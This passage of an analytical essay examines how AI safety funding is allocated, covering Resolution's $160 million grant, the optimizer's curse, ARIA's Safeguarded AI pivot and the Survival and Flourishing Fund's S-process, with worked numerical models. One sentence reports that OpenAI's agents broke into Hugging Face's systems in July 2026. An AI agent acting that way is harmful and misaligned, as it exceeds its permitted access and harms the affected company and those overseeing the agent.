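Researchers may also crowd into one approach because it is the best. If so, a funder that insists on variety will spend money on worse ideas. The earlier examples gave the shared assumption a 50% chance of being true. If the chance is 90%, backing ten approaches that rely on it gives a 59% chance of at least one success, compared with 41% for an even split between the two sides. Once the assumption is more than about 72% likely, moving even one of the ten to the other side lowers the chance of at least one success. These figures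 assume that each approach has a 10% chance of working if its own assumption is true, so a much better idea on the unpopular side could still deserve a grant.

A funder therefore has to judge why researchers agree. Their agreement is good evidence if separate teams reached the same view by different methods, but much weaker evidence if they trained together, read the same few papers or work on whatever the largest funders will pay for. Baines and colleagues note that alignment midtraining had become a prominent approach despite limited public evidence that it worked.

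## Resolution: $160 million for one new organisation

In June 2026, researchers from AISI, including members of the team that had run the Alignment Project, joined with Timaeus, a small non-profit, to start Resolution. A month later Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a non-profit, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

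### What the money is for

Geoffrey Irving, previously AISI's chief scientist, leads the research. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he played an important early role in developing training from human feedback, which became the main method for aligning language models. His co-founder Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

As Resolution explained at its launch, AI companies mostly react to bad behaviour as they find it, so they have little idea when their methods will stop working. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long tasks in the outside world. It listed five areas of research:

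- Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right.
- Learning theory explains how training shapes what a model does in new situations.
- Heuristic arguments are a way to estimate what a model knows, and how likely it is to do something very rare, without a full proof.
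- Game theory covers how AI systems respond to rules and to one another.
- Research on personas looks for simple patterns behind a model's varied behaviour.

The most ambitious result would be a proof that a training method becomes acceptably safe if it runs long enough on enough data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove similar results under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It plans to use AI models for much of the mathematics and coding.

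The base grant is $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to Resolution. A small part of the base grant will go to alignment researchers outside Resolution. Coefficient is the only funder so far, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. With 60 staff, the base grant would come to $1.8 million per person.

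The conditions on the last $52 million test whether Resolution can use more money, but not whether its research is working. Hiring good researchers is some evidence that the research is promising, since they may avoid a project they think is hopeless, but they may also come for the pay. Venture investors who fund in stages usually want to see a result before paying more.

### Coefficient's move to larger grants

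Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The funder has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries.

| Recipient | Grant | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation for theory and related experiments |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million for two years | AI control and other technical research |
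| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and tests that track AI progress |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | Drawing leading mathematicians into AI safety |

Together these grants equal about 30% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Resolution's grant alone is about 16%, which is very large for one organisation but leaves most of the budget for others. The bet is more concentrated within alignment theory, which had no large organisation before, according to Resolution.

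Redwood's funding grew after it had built a record that Coefficient could examine. It had already pioneered work on AI control when Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025, as TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate. Resolution's founders have individual records, but the organisation received its $160 million about a month after it launched.

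Coefficient wants more organisations like Resolution to exist. In Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, it calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

### Four reasons for one large grant

Coefficient and Resolution have explained their thinking in several places. Put together, their case has four premises:

1. Some teams are recognisably better than others, and a funder should let them grow.
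2. Research has fixed costs, and researchers achieve more when enough of them work closely together with plenty of computing power.
3. Grantmakers have too little time to make many small grants.
4. Powerful AI may arrive within a few years, so alignment researchers need money now.

### Why the best-looking team is usually overrated

Reviewers seem to have some ability to judge applicants. NIH reviewers agreed more about applicants than about projects, and Long-Term Future Fund grantees who had done similar work before tended to do better. But a funder that picks the team that looks best will usually overestimate it.

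*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Suppose a funder estimates the value of several options, and its errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because the funder overestimated it, so on average it is worth less than the funder expected. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

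The problem shrinks when the options' true values differ. The table gives results for three options with equally spaced true values, measured in standard deviations of the error. Smith and Winkler published these corrected figures in 2007, after a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
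|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move it further when the estimates are noisy. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, then

corrected estimate = average + *R* × (estimate − average)

where *R* is the reliability of the estimates.

Suppose a funder compares ten organisations that achieve, on average, 1 unit of good per dollar. The standard deviation is 0.3 for their true values and 0.6 for the funder's errors. Reliability is then 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2, the same as for three NIH reviewers judging strong applications. On average, the organisation that looks best will appear to achieve 2.03 units per dollar but really achieve 1.21. If the funder halves its errors, the winner will appear to achieve 1.65 but really achieve 1.33.

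The first dollar should still go to the best-looking organisation, but the correction reduces how much that organisation should receive. A funder that believed the 2.03 figure would keep giving until diminishing returns had halved what each extra dollar achieved before turning to an average organisation. With the corrected figure, it should switch after a fall of only 17%.

New organisations need a larger correction because funders know less about them. Suppose an established organisation and a new one both appear to achieve 2 units per dollar, but the first estimate has a reliability of 0.5 and the second 0.2. The corrected figures are 1.5 and 1.2. The new organisation would need an initial estimate of 3.5 units per dollar to match the established one's corrected figure.

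These figures are too pessimistic if payoffs are heavy-tailed. If a few organisations really are a hundred times better than average and the funder never makes errors that large, the funder should mostly believe a very high estimate. But alignment funders often estimate value by multiplying several guesses, such as the chance that a method works and the chance that companies adopt it. If two of those guesses are each ten times too high, the estimate is a hundred times too high.

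### Scientists with long, flexible funding

In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in a grant application from the geneticist Mario Capecchi. They thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was not worth pursuing. NIH funded him but advised him to drop the third project. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed.

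One famous success proves little, but *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested whether scientists achieve more when a funder gives them this freedom openly. It studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that picks outstanding biologists and lets them choose their own projects. Appointments usually last five years, and the institute typically renews them at least once. The first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review still gets two years of funding to wind down. NIH grants pay for specified projects, often for three years, and NIH reviewers are less forgiving when a project fails.

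Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the institute's scientists in age, field, funding and earlier successes.

| Outcome | Howard Hughes scientists compared with prize winners |
|---|---|
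| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers less successful than any the scientist had published before appointment | 35% more |

The Howard Hughes scientists had more successes and more failures than the prize winners. Their research also moved into newer subjects, which fits the idea that they took more risks. However, they had 1.39 times as many papers overall and 1.35 times as many failures, which suggests that failures made up about the same share of both groups' papers. The share of very highly cited papers was about 41% larger for the Howard Hughes scientists.

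The comparison cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of its terms. Besides generous research budgets, the institute's scientists had time, freedom, detailed feedback, regular meetings with other leading scientists and a prestigious title that may have attracted better students and more citations. To isolate the effect of money, a funder would have to give some scientists the same budget on NIH's terms. The institute also chose people it expected to do exceptionally well, and matching on past records can't remove an advantage that only the selectors could see.

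If the terms mattered most, a funder could offer them with small grants too. The institute's scientists also ran separate laboratories of roughly 10 to 25 people at many universities, rather than working as one team. The study supports patient funding for talented researchers, but it doesn't show that a funder should put 60 of them in one organisation.

### Fixed costs and critical mass

Good security is expensive, and AI companies may share their most advanced models only with organisations that can protect them. Suppose security and shared engineering cost each organisation $10 million, whatever its size. A single organisation with $160 million has $150 million left for research, while eight with $20 million each have only $80 million between them. If the fixed cost is $1 million, the figures are $159 million and $152 million, so the saving is small.

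Resolution also expects work in each of its research areas to help the others. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy in a debate between two AI systems, but this is useful only if training leads the systems to that strategy, and learning theory could show whether it would. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in two or three years, they get only four to six chances to combine their work.

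This is plausible for closely related questions, but it doesn't show how large the organisation should be. Most of the grant-size studies described earlier found that extra money achieved less once a researcher had enough. The founders also found that their approaches fitted together well while still working at AISI and Timaeus, so some of the benefit doesn't require a merger. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with other organisations where possible, which would spread one of the fixed costs, though its security rules may limit this.

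Resolution admits that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by hiring people whom new organisations need as founders. It does not plan to hire early-career researchers who need much training. If a researcher would have achieved 70% as much in their old job, the field gains only 30% of what they achieve at Resolution, plus whatever their replacement achieves in the old job.

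The gain should be larger when Resolution recruits from AI companies. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving argued that safety researchers at those companies face diminishing returns because there are already so many of them, and that more should move to governments or non-profits. By the same reasoning, an additional researcher at Resolution will eventually achieve less than one at a smaller group.

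### Saving grantmakers' time

Coefficient approved $160 million in six weeks, while AISI and its partners took almost seven months to allocate less than a quarter as much. For a funder limited by staff time, this is a strong reason to make large grants.

But extra checking is also most valuable on large grants. The field's 140 staff each handle about $13 million a year on average, or $1.1 million a month. If one of them spends another month on a $160 million grant and raises its value by 1%, that adds the equivalent of $1.6 million. This is more than the $1.1 million they would otherwise have handled, most of which would probably have gone to a reasonable project anyway. A busy funder should therefore cut the time it spends on small grants first.

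Coefficient also leaves much of the choosing to Resolution's staff, who must decide which research areas to expand, whom to hire and which outside projects to fund from the regranting budget. They probably know more about the research than Coefficient's grantmakers do, but they are judging their own work and that of close colleagues.

### If powerful AI arrives soon

Irving told Reed that he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he says it could take 10 to 20. A funder who expects it that soon cannot easily start with a small grant, wait for results and then expand, because a one-year trial would use up a third to a half of the time left.

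Short timelines are a reason to give money soon, but not necessarily to a new organisation. Suppose Resolution starts with 10 people, grows steadily to 60 over two years and then stays that size. It would do 70 person-years of work by the end of the second year and 130 by the end of the third, so almost half of the three years' work would come in the last year. If superintelligence arrives after only two years, Resolution will have just reached full size. Established organisations can use some of the money sooner if they have good projects ready.

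The case for funding a new organisation is stronger if AI models can do much of its research, because it would then depend less on hiring. Resolution argues that theory suits automation because researchers can catch mistakes better with proofs than with experiments alone. It cites AI's recent disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős, as a sign that models can now help. But it warns that models lack the judgment to choose the right theorems and experiments, and that automation may not work in time.

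Rapid progress can also overtake a large project before it produces anything, as happened to part of a British programme.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, put £59 million (about $79 million) into a single approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify such guarantees.

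The programme had three parts. Some teams would build tools for describing a system mathematically and checking proofs about it. One non-profit would get £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. It had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected general-purpose models to soon gain many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop. He had also concluded that he would probably not select any of the applicants.

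ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, acknowledged in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the hope of agreement on gatekeepers had faded too. She redirected the programme towards making society more resilient.

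ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools, which it still hopes will let AI agents write software along with proofs that it works as intended. In its latest call, ARIA offers money to teams that build security-critical software in eight-week cycles while another team tries to break it. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure. But a donor who wanted powerful AI to operate only behind a gatekeeper would now be paying mainly for more secure software.

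Several parts of ARIA's plan depended on how fast AI would improve, and faster progress undermined them together. ARIA had spread the work over many teams, but this was still a correlated failure within one approach. ARIA could save the £18 million because it had not yet awarded it. Coefficient has already promised Resolution $108 million, so if AI progress overtakes one of Resolution's research areas, Resolution itself will have to move the money.

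### Several approaches inside one organisation

Resolution can change direction more easily than ARIA could, because it did not start with a single plan. It says its list of research areas is not fixed, and it has since set up a team for agent foundations, which it had originally listed as part of game theory. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, describes the team's work as theory for understanding minds, in the tradition of MIRI. He thinks this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. Irving expects it soon, so Resolution is hedging on when superintelligence will arrive as well as on which methods will work.

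Housing several approaches in one organisation may cost little in diversification. Suppose each of five approaches has a 10% chance of success, but any organisation has a 20% chance of collapsing first, perhaps because its leaders fall out. With five separate organisations, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 34%

With all five approaches in one organisation, it is

0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 33%

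If working together raises each approach's chance from 10% to 11%, the single organisation does slightly better, at 35%.

A greater danger is an assumption that all the approaches share. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, all of Resolution's approaches may fail to produce a solution. Irving argues that the research would still be useful if it showed why alignment is so hard, because that evidence could persuade governments to slow AI development or stop companies from relying on an unsafe method.

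A single organisation may also come to pursue fewer approaches over time. Resolution says safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, and it worries that the same could happen to its own research. To prevent this, it gives each research director substantial control over a team's direction, culture and hiring. But the directors all report to Irving, so if two of them want the same $10 million, he will probably decide who gets it.

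## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: dividing the decision among independent judges

A funder can also let several people each direct part of its budget, so that no single view decides everything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has worked this way since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. About $29 million of the $34 million it allocated in 2025 went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The AI total includes policy work and journalism as well as alignment research.

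### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, with S for "simulation". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describe the main steps:

1. The funders choose 4 to 12 "recommenders" to read the applications.
2. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has.
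3. The recommenders discuss the applications over several meetings and revise their curves.
4. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money they would entrust to each.
5. A program calculates where the money would go. Anyone can change a curve and see what difference it makes.
6. The funders make final adjustments and decide whether to pay.

The recommenders don't vote. In an earlier round, the program gave them turns, each time putting $1,000 of one recommender's money into the applicant that person's curves then ranked highest. Money from every recommender counted toward an applicant's total, so the applicant became less attractive to all of them as its funding grew.

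### How one supporter can outweigh an average

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, direct $30,000 each, and three applicants could each use up to $120,000. Each judge gives an applicant's first dollar a value *v*, and later dollars are worth steadily less:

value of the next dollar = *v* × (1 − *m*/120)

Here *m* is the money the applicant already has from both judges, in thousands of dollars. Ana and Ben agree about applicants X and Y but disagree completely about Z.

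| Applicant | Ana's *v* | Ben's *v* | Average | Grant using the average | Grant under the S-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 8 | $36,000 | $22,000 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Z | 10 | 0 | 5 | $0 | $30,000 |

A funder that averages the curves spends its $60,000 on X and Y, at which point another dollar to either is worth 5.6. Z's first dollar is worth only 5 on average, so Z gets nothing.

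Under the S-process, Ana funds Z first. Even after giving it $30,000, she values another dollar there at 10 × (1 − 30/120) = 7.5, more than she values a dollar to X or Y. Ben gives X its first $15,000 and then divides his money between X and Y. Z receives the largest grant even though it has the lowest average.

Some venture firms let one enthusiastic partner approve a deal for the same reason. The S-process adds a budget, so Ana can't support everything she likes. The funder can also limit her influence. If it entrusts $45,000 to Ben and $15,000 to Ana, Z's grant falls to $15,000, while X gets $29,000 and Y gets $16,000.

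SFF's 2025 results suggest how often this matters. The recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and the program also allocated some money through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which used the average of everyone's curves. Of the 88 grants, 30 received money from only one track and nothing from the average. These were mostly small and made up only 13% of the money. The count is a rough guide, because several people in a track may have liked the same project, and some projects may have received nothing from the average because the track had already given them enough.

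The curves also have weaknesses. If Y doubles its request and Ben accepts that it could use $240,000, his curve for Y falls half as fast and Y's grant rises from $8,000 to about $10,400, even though its project is no better. In the earlier round, recommenders also had to draw curves that only fell. These can't describe a project that needs $50,000 before it can achieve anything, such as an experiment that works only on a large model.

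### The 2026 round

SFF's main round in 2026 was its largest. Manifund reports that twelve recommenders allocated $63.1 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate for the Main Track in its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also supports Coefficient, joined as a second funder and provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million.

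| Who directed the money | SFF's estimate ($ million) | Result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Main Track | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no figure | 10.4 |

SFF had set up the Freedom Track as a small specialised group, but it directed about half the money. If it again had three recommenders, as in 2025, a quarter of the judges controlled half the budget. The number of judges is therefore a poor measure of how widely a funder has divided its decision, since the funder can still give a few of them control over most of the money.

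The round also had problems. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the S-process, said it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company did not carry out some of the grants recommenders wanted. It says it does not want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October, SFF withdrew one recommendation after learning of public statements it found objectionable.

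In these cases, the support of one judge was not enough. Some check of this kind is reasonable because a judge who thinks a grant is dangerous can't block it alone. In the example, Ben can value Z at zero, but he can stop Ana from funding it only by persuading her or the funder. In 2026, SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. SFF says these opinions are not binding and that its earlier suggestion that the panel could veto grants was wrong. Three of the four panel members it has named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received SFF grants in 2025, so they were judging proposals from organisations that may compete with them for money.

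### Forty people with their own budgets

SFF also runs a faster program, Speculation Grants, in which about 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants without waiting for a round. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an applicant usually needs to convince one of these 40 people first.

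This suits unusual ideas much better than a majority vote does. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of liking an idea, independently of the others. If all 40 read it, the chance that at least one supports it is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The same idea would have less than a 1% chance of winning two votes out of three, as New Zealand's Explorer Grants require. If one reader's approval were enough, it would have a 40% chance of being funded even with only ten readers. But a harmful project would be just as likely to be funded if each reader had a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one.

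The organisations that won recommendations in 2025 had already received about $7.7 million in Speculation Grants. Only $0.6 million of this exceeded what the round's recommenders later thought each organisation should get. However, these figures leave out Speculation Grants to applicants that the round rejected.

### Lightcone Commons and grantmaking.ai

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, opened it to more funders in July 2026 on a new platform. As he explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and funders choose how much money to entrust to each evaluator. Funders can also bring their own evaluators or pick projects themselves. By November, the platform had 15 evaluators and was expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

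Under Lightcone's rule, evaluators who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. In the example above, Ana liked X but left it entirely to Ben. Under this rule, she would pay about $2,300 towards X, leaving about $27,700 for Z.

Lightcone Commons has no procedure for one funder or evaluator to block another's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to use the same platform. The lack of a veto protects projects like Z, but it leaves each funder responsible for noticing when a project could do harm.

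At SFF, some people can make immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into that person's budget. These grantmakers therefore run out of money unless they correctly predict which projects the evaluators will like. This rewards agreement with the evaluators rather than the success of the projects, which may take years to show.

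The $1 million round at grantmaking.ai was open to public comment. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, it had three reviewers, offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. At least 58 applicants whom the reviewers had endorsed got nothing. Most of the applications were public, so other donors could still fund those applicants. Lightcone Commons also imported recent applications for its own evaluators to consider, which let applicants get a second opinion without applying again.

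### Whether the judges make different mistakes

Splitting a budget among judges gives some of the protection of a diversified portfolio without drawing lots. If one judge is wrong about which research matters, the others' grants may still succeed, as long as those judges don't make the same mistake.

Suppose *n* judges direct equal shares of a budget, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*. The budget is then as well protected as if it had this many fully independent judges:

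*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Twelve judges count as twelve independent judges if *ρ* is 0, as about six if it is 0.1, and as fewer than three if it is 0.3. Doubling the panel to 24 hardly helps when *ρ* is 0.3, since even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 3.3.

Nobody has measured this correlation for SFF or Lightcone Commons, but their judges have ties to one another. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025 and are now Lightcone evaluators. Soares is president of MIRI, which another evaluator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and is one of its evaluators, and his organisation received $1.3 million from SFF in 2025. Tallinn and Moskovitz give money through both. The judges may still disagree about particular projects, but if they have learned from the same sources and theories, they could all overlook the same kind of research.

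The judges also see one another's views. SFF's recommenders revise their curves after discussion, and Lightcone Commons shows each evaluator's priorities to all the others by default. As the staged NIH panels showed, agreement after discussion is poor evidence that the judges are right. A commenter on the grantmaking.ai announcement suggested collecting reviewers' first opinions privately and then recording how they changed. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for that round. Recording opinions before and after discussion would take little effort and would show a funder how much its judges influence one another.

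Lightcone's evaluators also earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. At the full rate, they would earn $900,000 from a $45 million round, or $60,000 each on average. The fee attracts capable people, but it also gives them a reason to favour projects that large funders already like.

The low agreement among researchers in the *TASTE* study might mean that their errors are independent, but it could also mean that they were all guessing. If the judges know little about which proposals will succeed, dividing the budget among them works much like a lottery but takes far more of their time. The extra time is justified only if they can pick proposals better than chance would.

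### What the judging costs in time

Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work at first, then 20 to 30 hours in each round. Fifteen new evaluators would spend at least 600 to 750 hours on the first round, or about one hour for every $60,000 to $75,000 granted. At five times the minimum, they would still grant $12,000 to $15,000 per hour. Across all AI safety funders, staff handle roughly $6,500 per working hour. That figure includes administration and support staff, so the comparison favors Lightcone Commons, but dividing the decision need not be slow when the round is large.

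Small rounds take more reviewer time per dollar. At grantmaking.ai, 438 applications remained after reviewers had screened out the weakest. If three reviewers had spent ten minutes on each, they would have needed a total of 219 hours to give away $1 million, or one hour for every $4,600.

SFF expects every recommender to look at every application at least briefly, so much of their time goes into reading applications that others also read. Lightcone Commons has dropped this requirement, which lets evaluators keep to subjects they know. This saves time, but an application in a neglected subject might have only one competent reader, or none.

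### Why a small donor should look at the whole field

A small donor doesn't need to balance their own grants among approaches, because what matters is the balance of the whole field's funding, including their grants.

Suppose an approach's results grow with the square root of its funding, and that control and theory are equally promising. If the field spends $81 million on control and $9 million on theory, the next dollar achieves three times as much in theory as in control, because √81/√9 = 3. A donor who divides $100,000 equally between them achieves a third less than one who gives it all to theory. Giving it all to theory raises spending there by only about 1%, so the last dollar does almost as much good as the first. Theory would remain the better choice even if control were twice as promising.

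If the aim is for someone to solve the problem, it doesn't matter whose grant paid for the solution, so the risk that all of this donor's grants will fail is no reason to spread them.

The donor does have to know what others are funding. SFF helps by publishing recommendations that Tallinn did not fully fund, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Even with good information, donors may all wait for someone else to pay. Lightcone Commons points out that investors want to be first into a good company, whereas donors want to be last, so that they can keep their money for things only they would fund. Donors can also give too much to the same area. If 20 donors notice that theory has only $9 million and each gives it $5 million, theory ends up with $109 million, more than control has. A platform that shows donors one another's plans before they commit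 can prevent both problems.

### When one funder dominates

Coefficient provides more than half of the field's money, so it can change the balance of the field by itself. Suppose the field should ideally spend equally on control and theory, and the other funders have given $700 million to control and $150 million to theory. Coefficient can bring each to $925 million by giving $225 million of its $1 billion to control and $775 million to theory.

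Now suppose a small donor gives another $1 million to theory, and Coefficient moves $500,000 of its planned funding from theory to control to keep the field balanced. The donor has in effect given half the money to each. Total spending has increased, but the donor has had no influence over the split between the two.

In practice, Coefficient can't respond this precisely. It may not know about the donation, and it has too few staff to reconsider every grant. It may also disagree about the ideal balance. If Coefficient gives little to theory because it underrates the work, a small donor can do unusually well by funding it. But a donor who finds a project without Coefficient's support should try to learn why. If Coefficient studied the project and found a flaw, the donor should take that seriously. If nobody there had time to look, the lack of support isn't evidence about the project's quality.

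A dominant funder also makes the field depend on one organisation's judgment. SFF and Lightcone Commons together expect to distribute about $109 million in 2026, or 6% of the field's total. Even if their judges were entirely independent, they could offset only a small part of any mistake by Coefficient. Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient's budget and almost half of SFF's 2026 round, which shows that one donor can give through several sets of judges. If Coefficient let outside judges direct a tenth of its budget, it would nearly double the amount the field distributes this way.

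## What the cases share, where they differ, and how one budget should be split

The table compares the eight cases on the points that matter most for dividing a budget.

| Case | Who judges | How informative the judgment is | How unequal the results are | What deciding costs | Whether results arrive in time to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants | At least three reviewers, then a panel | Reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers of strong proposals; correlation with citations about 0.1 | Mean citations 2.5 times the median | Critiques of every application, panel discussion of about half | After years, and only as papers, citations and patents |
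| *TASTE* proposals | Four researchers per question | 53% agreement, close to chance; validity unknown | Unknown | About ten minutes per proposal for each rater | No, the study did not follow the research |
| Explorer Grants | Three assessors, then chance | Unknown | Unknown | Ten days' work for the typical applicant | Inconclusive after 3.8 years |
| Swiss National Science Foundation | A panel, then chance for close calls | Members agree closely, but separate panels may not; validity unknown | Unknown | Referees' reports and panel meetings | Not yet |
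| Venture capital | Partners, sometimes one alone | Correlation with returns about 0.1 at one firm | 6% of startups produced about half the money | Partners' time and the first instalments | Often, when a company needs more money |
| Alignment Project | Assessors, then an independent panel | Unknown | Unknown | Almost seven months for 60 grants | Milestones show progress, but not what the work is worth |
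| Resolution | Coefficient's grantmakers | Unknown | Unknown | Six weeks for one grant | Later money depends on hiring and computing needs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Twelve recommenders in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Every recommender looks at every application | Unknown |

Only NIH and venture capital have figures for how well judgments predict results. In both cases the correlation is about 0.1, measured among projects that had already passed some selection. The three alignment funders have no such figure, so they must borrow one from other fields or guess.

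In New Zealand and at the Alignment Project, a quick first look decided most applications. Small funds also struggle to review every application in depth. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a grant round for many kinds of projects, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. The evaluators turned down some good ideas because they could not study them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

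Alignment funders also get less feedback than venture investors, so they have to get more decisions right at the start, even though their judgment is probably no better.

### What a score is worth

A simple model shows how much a funder loses by ignoring scores that predict value only weakly. Suppose the value of projects in a pool is lognormal, so its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the standard deviation of that curve, σ, measures how unequal the projects are. Reviewers' scores also follow a bell curve, and their correlation with the logarithm of value is *r*.

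If a project scores *s* standard deviations above average, the logarithm of its value is on average *rσs* higher than for the whole pool, and a variance of σ²(1 − *r*²) remains. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the exponential of the average logarithm plus half the variance. Dividing by the pool's mean gives

expected value = exp(*rσs* − *r*²σ²/2) × the pool's mean

The other fields suggest rough values for σ. If the best 6% of startups produce 50–60% of the money, σ is between about 1.6 and 1.8. Citations to NIH grants have a mean 2.5 times the median, which gives a σ of about 1.4. With σ = 2, the best 1% of projects would produce 37% of all the value. Nobody knows the figure for alignment research, but 2 is reasonable for people who expect a few breakthroughs to matter most.

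Choosing *r* takes more care, because the correlations of 0.1 in the table concern citations and returns themselves, not their logarithms. A few enormous successes make such a correlation small even when scores are fairly informative. In this model,

correlation with value = *rσ* / √(exp(σ²) − 1)

A correlation of 0.1 with value therefore corresponds to an *r* of about 0.17 for NIH grants and 0.24 for startups. A range from 0.1 to 0.3 covers both. With σ = 2, scores in that range have the following effect on expected value, where 1 is the average for the pool:

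| Score, in standard deviations above average | Expected value if *r* = 0.1 | Expected value if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.77 |

A project with an average score is worth less than the pool's mean value because rare successes raise that mean and are somewhat more common among high-scoring projects.

Two projects close together in the ranking are almost equally good bets. If their scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the better one is worth only 4% more when *r* is 0.1, and 13% more when it is 0.3. A funder that tosses a coin between them gives up half of that difference on average. But a funder that draws at random from the whole pool can give up much more. The next table shows how much better a funder would do by funding the top-scoring tenth than by drawing at random.

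| Inequality of projects (σ) | Value per project if *r* = 0.1 | Value per project if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 times a random draw | 1.63 times |
| 2 | 1.40 times | 2.48 times |
| 3 | 1.63 times | 3.51 times |

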